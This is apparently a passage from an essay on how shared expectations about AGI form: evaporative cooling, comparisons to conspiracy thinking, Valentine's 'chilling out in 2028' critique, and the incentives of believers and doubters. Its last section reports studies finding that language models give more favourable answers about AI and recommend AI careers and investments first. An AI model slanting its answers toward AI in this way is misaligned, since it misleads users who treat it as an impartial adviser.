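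A group can look more convinced after a failed prediction simply because its doubters leave and its committed members stay. Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" describes this effect. According to a forum discussion of Kelly's paper, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, the paper undermines one of the essay's sources, the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*. Suppose that five members of a group are 90% sure of a prediction and five are 50% sure, an average of 70%. The date passes, everyone loses ten points of confidence, and the five who are now at 40% leave. The remaining members average 80%, so the group seems more certain although every person in it has become less so. This arithmetic works whether or not the book was accurate, but nobody appears to have measured the effect among people who expect AGI.

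Some of those people have not become more fervent when faced with unwelcome evidence. In 2025 one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, replying to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, wrote that his timeline had lengthened by about a year and that he now saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The group moved its dates earlier again in 2026. Their forecasts are also harder to refute than Martin's, because the events of a single night can't disprove a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

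### Whether AGI is like a conspiracy theory

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (MIT Technology Review, 30 October 2025), likens belief in AGI to conspiracy thinking because the idea is vague, its predicted arrival date keeps moving, and believers feel they have seen a truth that others miss. Heaven called a machine smarter than humans at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that computers and the internet existed when people were promoting them, whereas AGI does not. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reports that Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, saw "forms of magical thinking" in popular ideas about AGI.

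Belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory in its vagueness. If nobody defines AGI, a believer can always move the date or announce that it has arrived, and companies have reasons to do both. But Vallor's point applies to every technology before its invention, including the ones that later worked. And conspiracy theories usually concern a secret plot, while AI companies state their aim openly and raise money for it.

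A more serious difference is that belief in AGI has led people to make predictions that could fail. Conspiracy theorists typically take missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, whereas many people who expect AGI soon have published probabilities, dates and benchmark forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expect AGI later. According to Todd, company leaders' recent forecasts were usually only slightly too early, though several of their boldest claims failed. The description of AGI as a dream that has lost touch with reality is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, although those proofs do not amount to AGI.

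Other critics worry more about the belief's political effects. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and leave the decision to a few technologists (Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). This objection could be correct even if AGI is close. A forecaster can think companies will probably build AGI by 2030 and also that governments could stop them.

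### Alarm that always seems to rise

A similar criticism came from inside the community that worries most about AI. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a writer called Valentine compared the community's alarm to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever without getting any higher. Valentine suggested that each year's warnings sound more urgent than the last, while the claim that AGI is imminent stays the same.

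Valentine guessed that people who carry an old, unrecognised distress find relief when others share their sense of doom, and so encourage each other to make the danger sound worse. Valentine offered no measurements to support this theory and conceded that people to whom it did not apply might be unable to prove that. Valentine therefore proposed that if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it had in mid-2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

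The main reply was that 2028 was too early. One commenter thought that most people with fairly short timelines favoured 2032 to 2037, and that about 80% of recorded predictions gave no reason to expect a transformed world by 2028. Valentine answered, "I honestly didn't know that", having had the impression that almost everyone else was talking about the next few years.

That exchange is better evidence about how a shared expectation forms than the theory of hidden distress is. Early dates spread further than late ones. *AI 2027* had an animated website and a YouTube video, and another commenter complained that people cited a Metaculus forecast of "weakly general AI" by January 2027 as evidence that experts expected human-level AGI within a few years. A participant can therefore overestimate how many colleagues expect AGI soon, even if nobody lied. There may even be good reasons to discuss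 early dates more, since they would leave governments less time to prepare.

Rising alarm can also be a correct response to rising capability. Testing this requires comparing the warnings with a measure that does not depend on anyone's mood, such as the length of tasks that models can complete. By that measure, AI had improved a great deal by the end of 2026, so 2028 is unlikely to look much like 2025. But this does not show that the community's fears are proportionate, because Valentine's criticism was mainly about fear of catastrophe, and more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous.

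### Who gains from belief and from doubt

AI companies can attract investors, employees and customers more easily if AGI seems close. Warnings that AI might overthrow humanity can also help, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who warn most loudly about AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Valentine, who was once close to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation connected with AI safety, suspected that the center's main effect on the field was to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. Neither claim is backed by measurements, but both describe how warnings could promote AI development as promises do.

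Large investments are weaker evidence of conviction than they seem. Suppose that a stake in an AI company costs $1, and will be worth $30 if AGI arrives within five years and 50 cents if it does not. An investor who gives AGI only a 10% chance should expect the stake to be worth:

0.1 × $30 + 0.9 × $0.50 = $3.45

This investor would buy eagerly while being 90% sure that AGI is *not* near. Journalists and competitors who see only the purchase may conclude that someone well informed expects AGI soon, and raise their own estimates. If other investors follow them, the purchase will have created a consensus that AGI is near, even though the buyer thought this unlikely.

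Doubters have incentives as well. A critic who has long called AI overhyped has readers who want to hear it again, and would lose face by changing position. In the early 2000s most of the professional pressure favored doubt. People in the field dismissed AGI as "crackpot stuff", a phrase HOLO takes from Heaven's essay, and a young researcher who expected AGI had good reason to keep quiet. By 2025 AGI was an ordinary topic in the technology industry, and an employee of an AI company might have found it more awkward to doubt AGI than to expect it.

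Such pressures also affected scholars. Festinger and his colleagues gained a famous case from a dramatic story, and many later writers repeated it without contacting the people involved. Critics of AI who use that story to explain away other people's beliefs are relying on a study in which the researchers intervened in events and misreported the result.

### Language models' answers about AGI

People now ask chatbots about AI's future too, so the models' answers could become part of the shared expectation. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, gave a 39-question survey about AGI to seven language models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and to three groups of people. The questions covered trust, safety, jobs, privacy and possible benefits to medicine and science, with answers on a scale of 1 to 5, such as very unexcited to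 very excited. The researchers tested the models on three consecutive days. Dolan (2026), in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*, reported on the version published in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*.

The people averaged 2.97, almost exactly neutral. Every model averaged higher, from 3.32 to 4.12, with GPT-4 the most positive and Bard closer to neutral.

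These scores measure how favourable the answers were, not predictions of when AGI will arrive. A person could be very excited about AGI and not expect it until 2100. The gap alone does not show that the models were biased, because there is no correct level of excitement. The result also may not hold for newer models, since GPT-4 and Bard came out in 2023 and companies adjust how their models answer such questions from one release to the next.

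In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models to estimate salaries, a task with correct answers. The models overestimated pay for AI-related jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers asked for open-ended advice about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, most of the models' lists of recommendations included AI, usually in first place. A student who asks several chatbots what to study might take their agreement as independent support, though the models may have learned the same preference from similar text.

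Bojić and colleagues suggest that language models could subtly shift public opinion, and note a possible conflict of interest, because some of the organisations behind the models are also trying to build AGI. But their survey did not test whether anyone changed their mind after reading a model's answers. Such an effect is possible, since chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories in experiments. Researchers could test for it by having some people discuss AGI with a chatbot and others discuss an unrelated subject, then asking both groups when they expect AGI to arrive.
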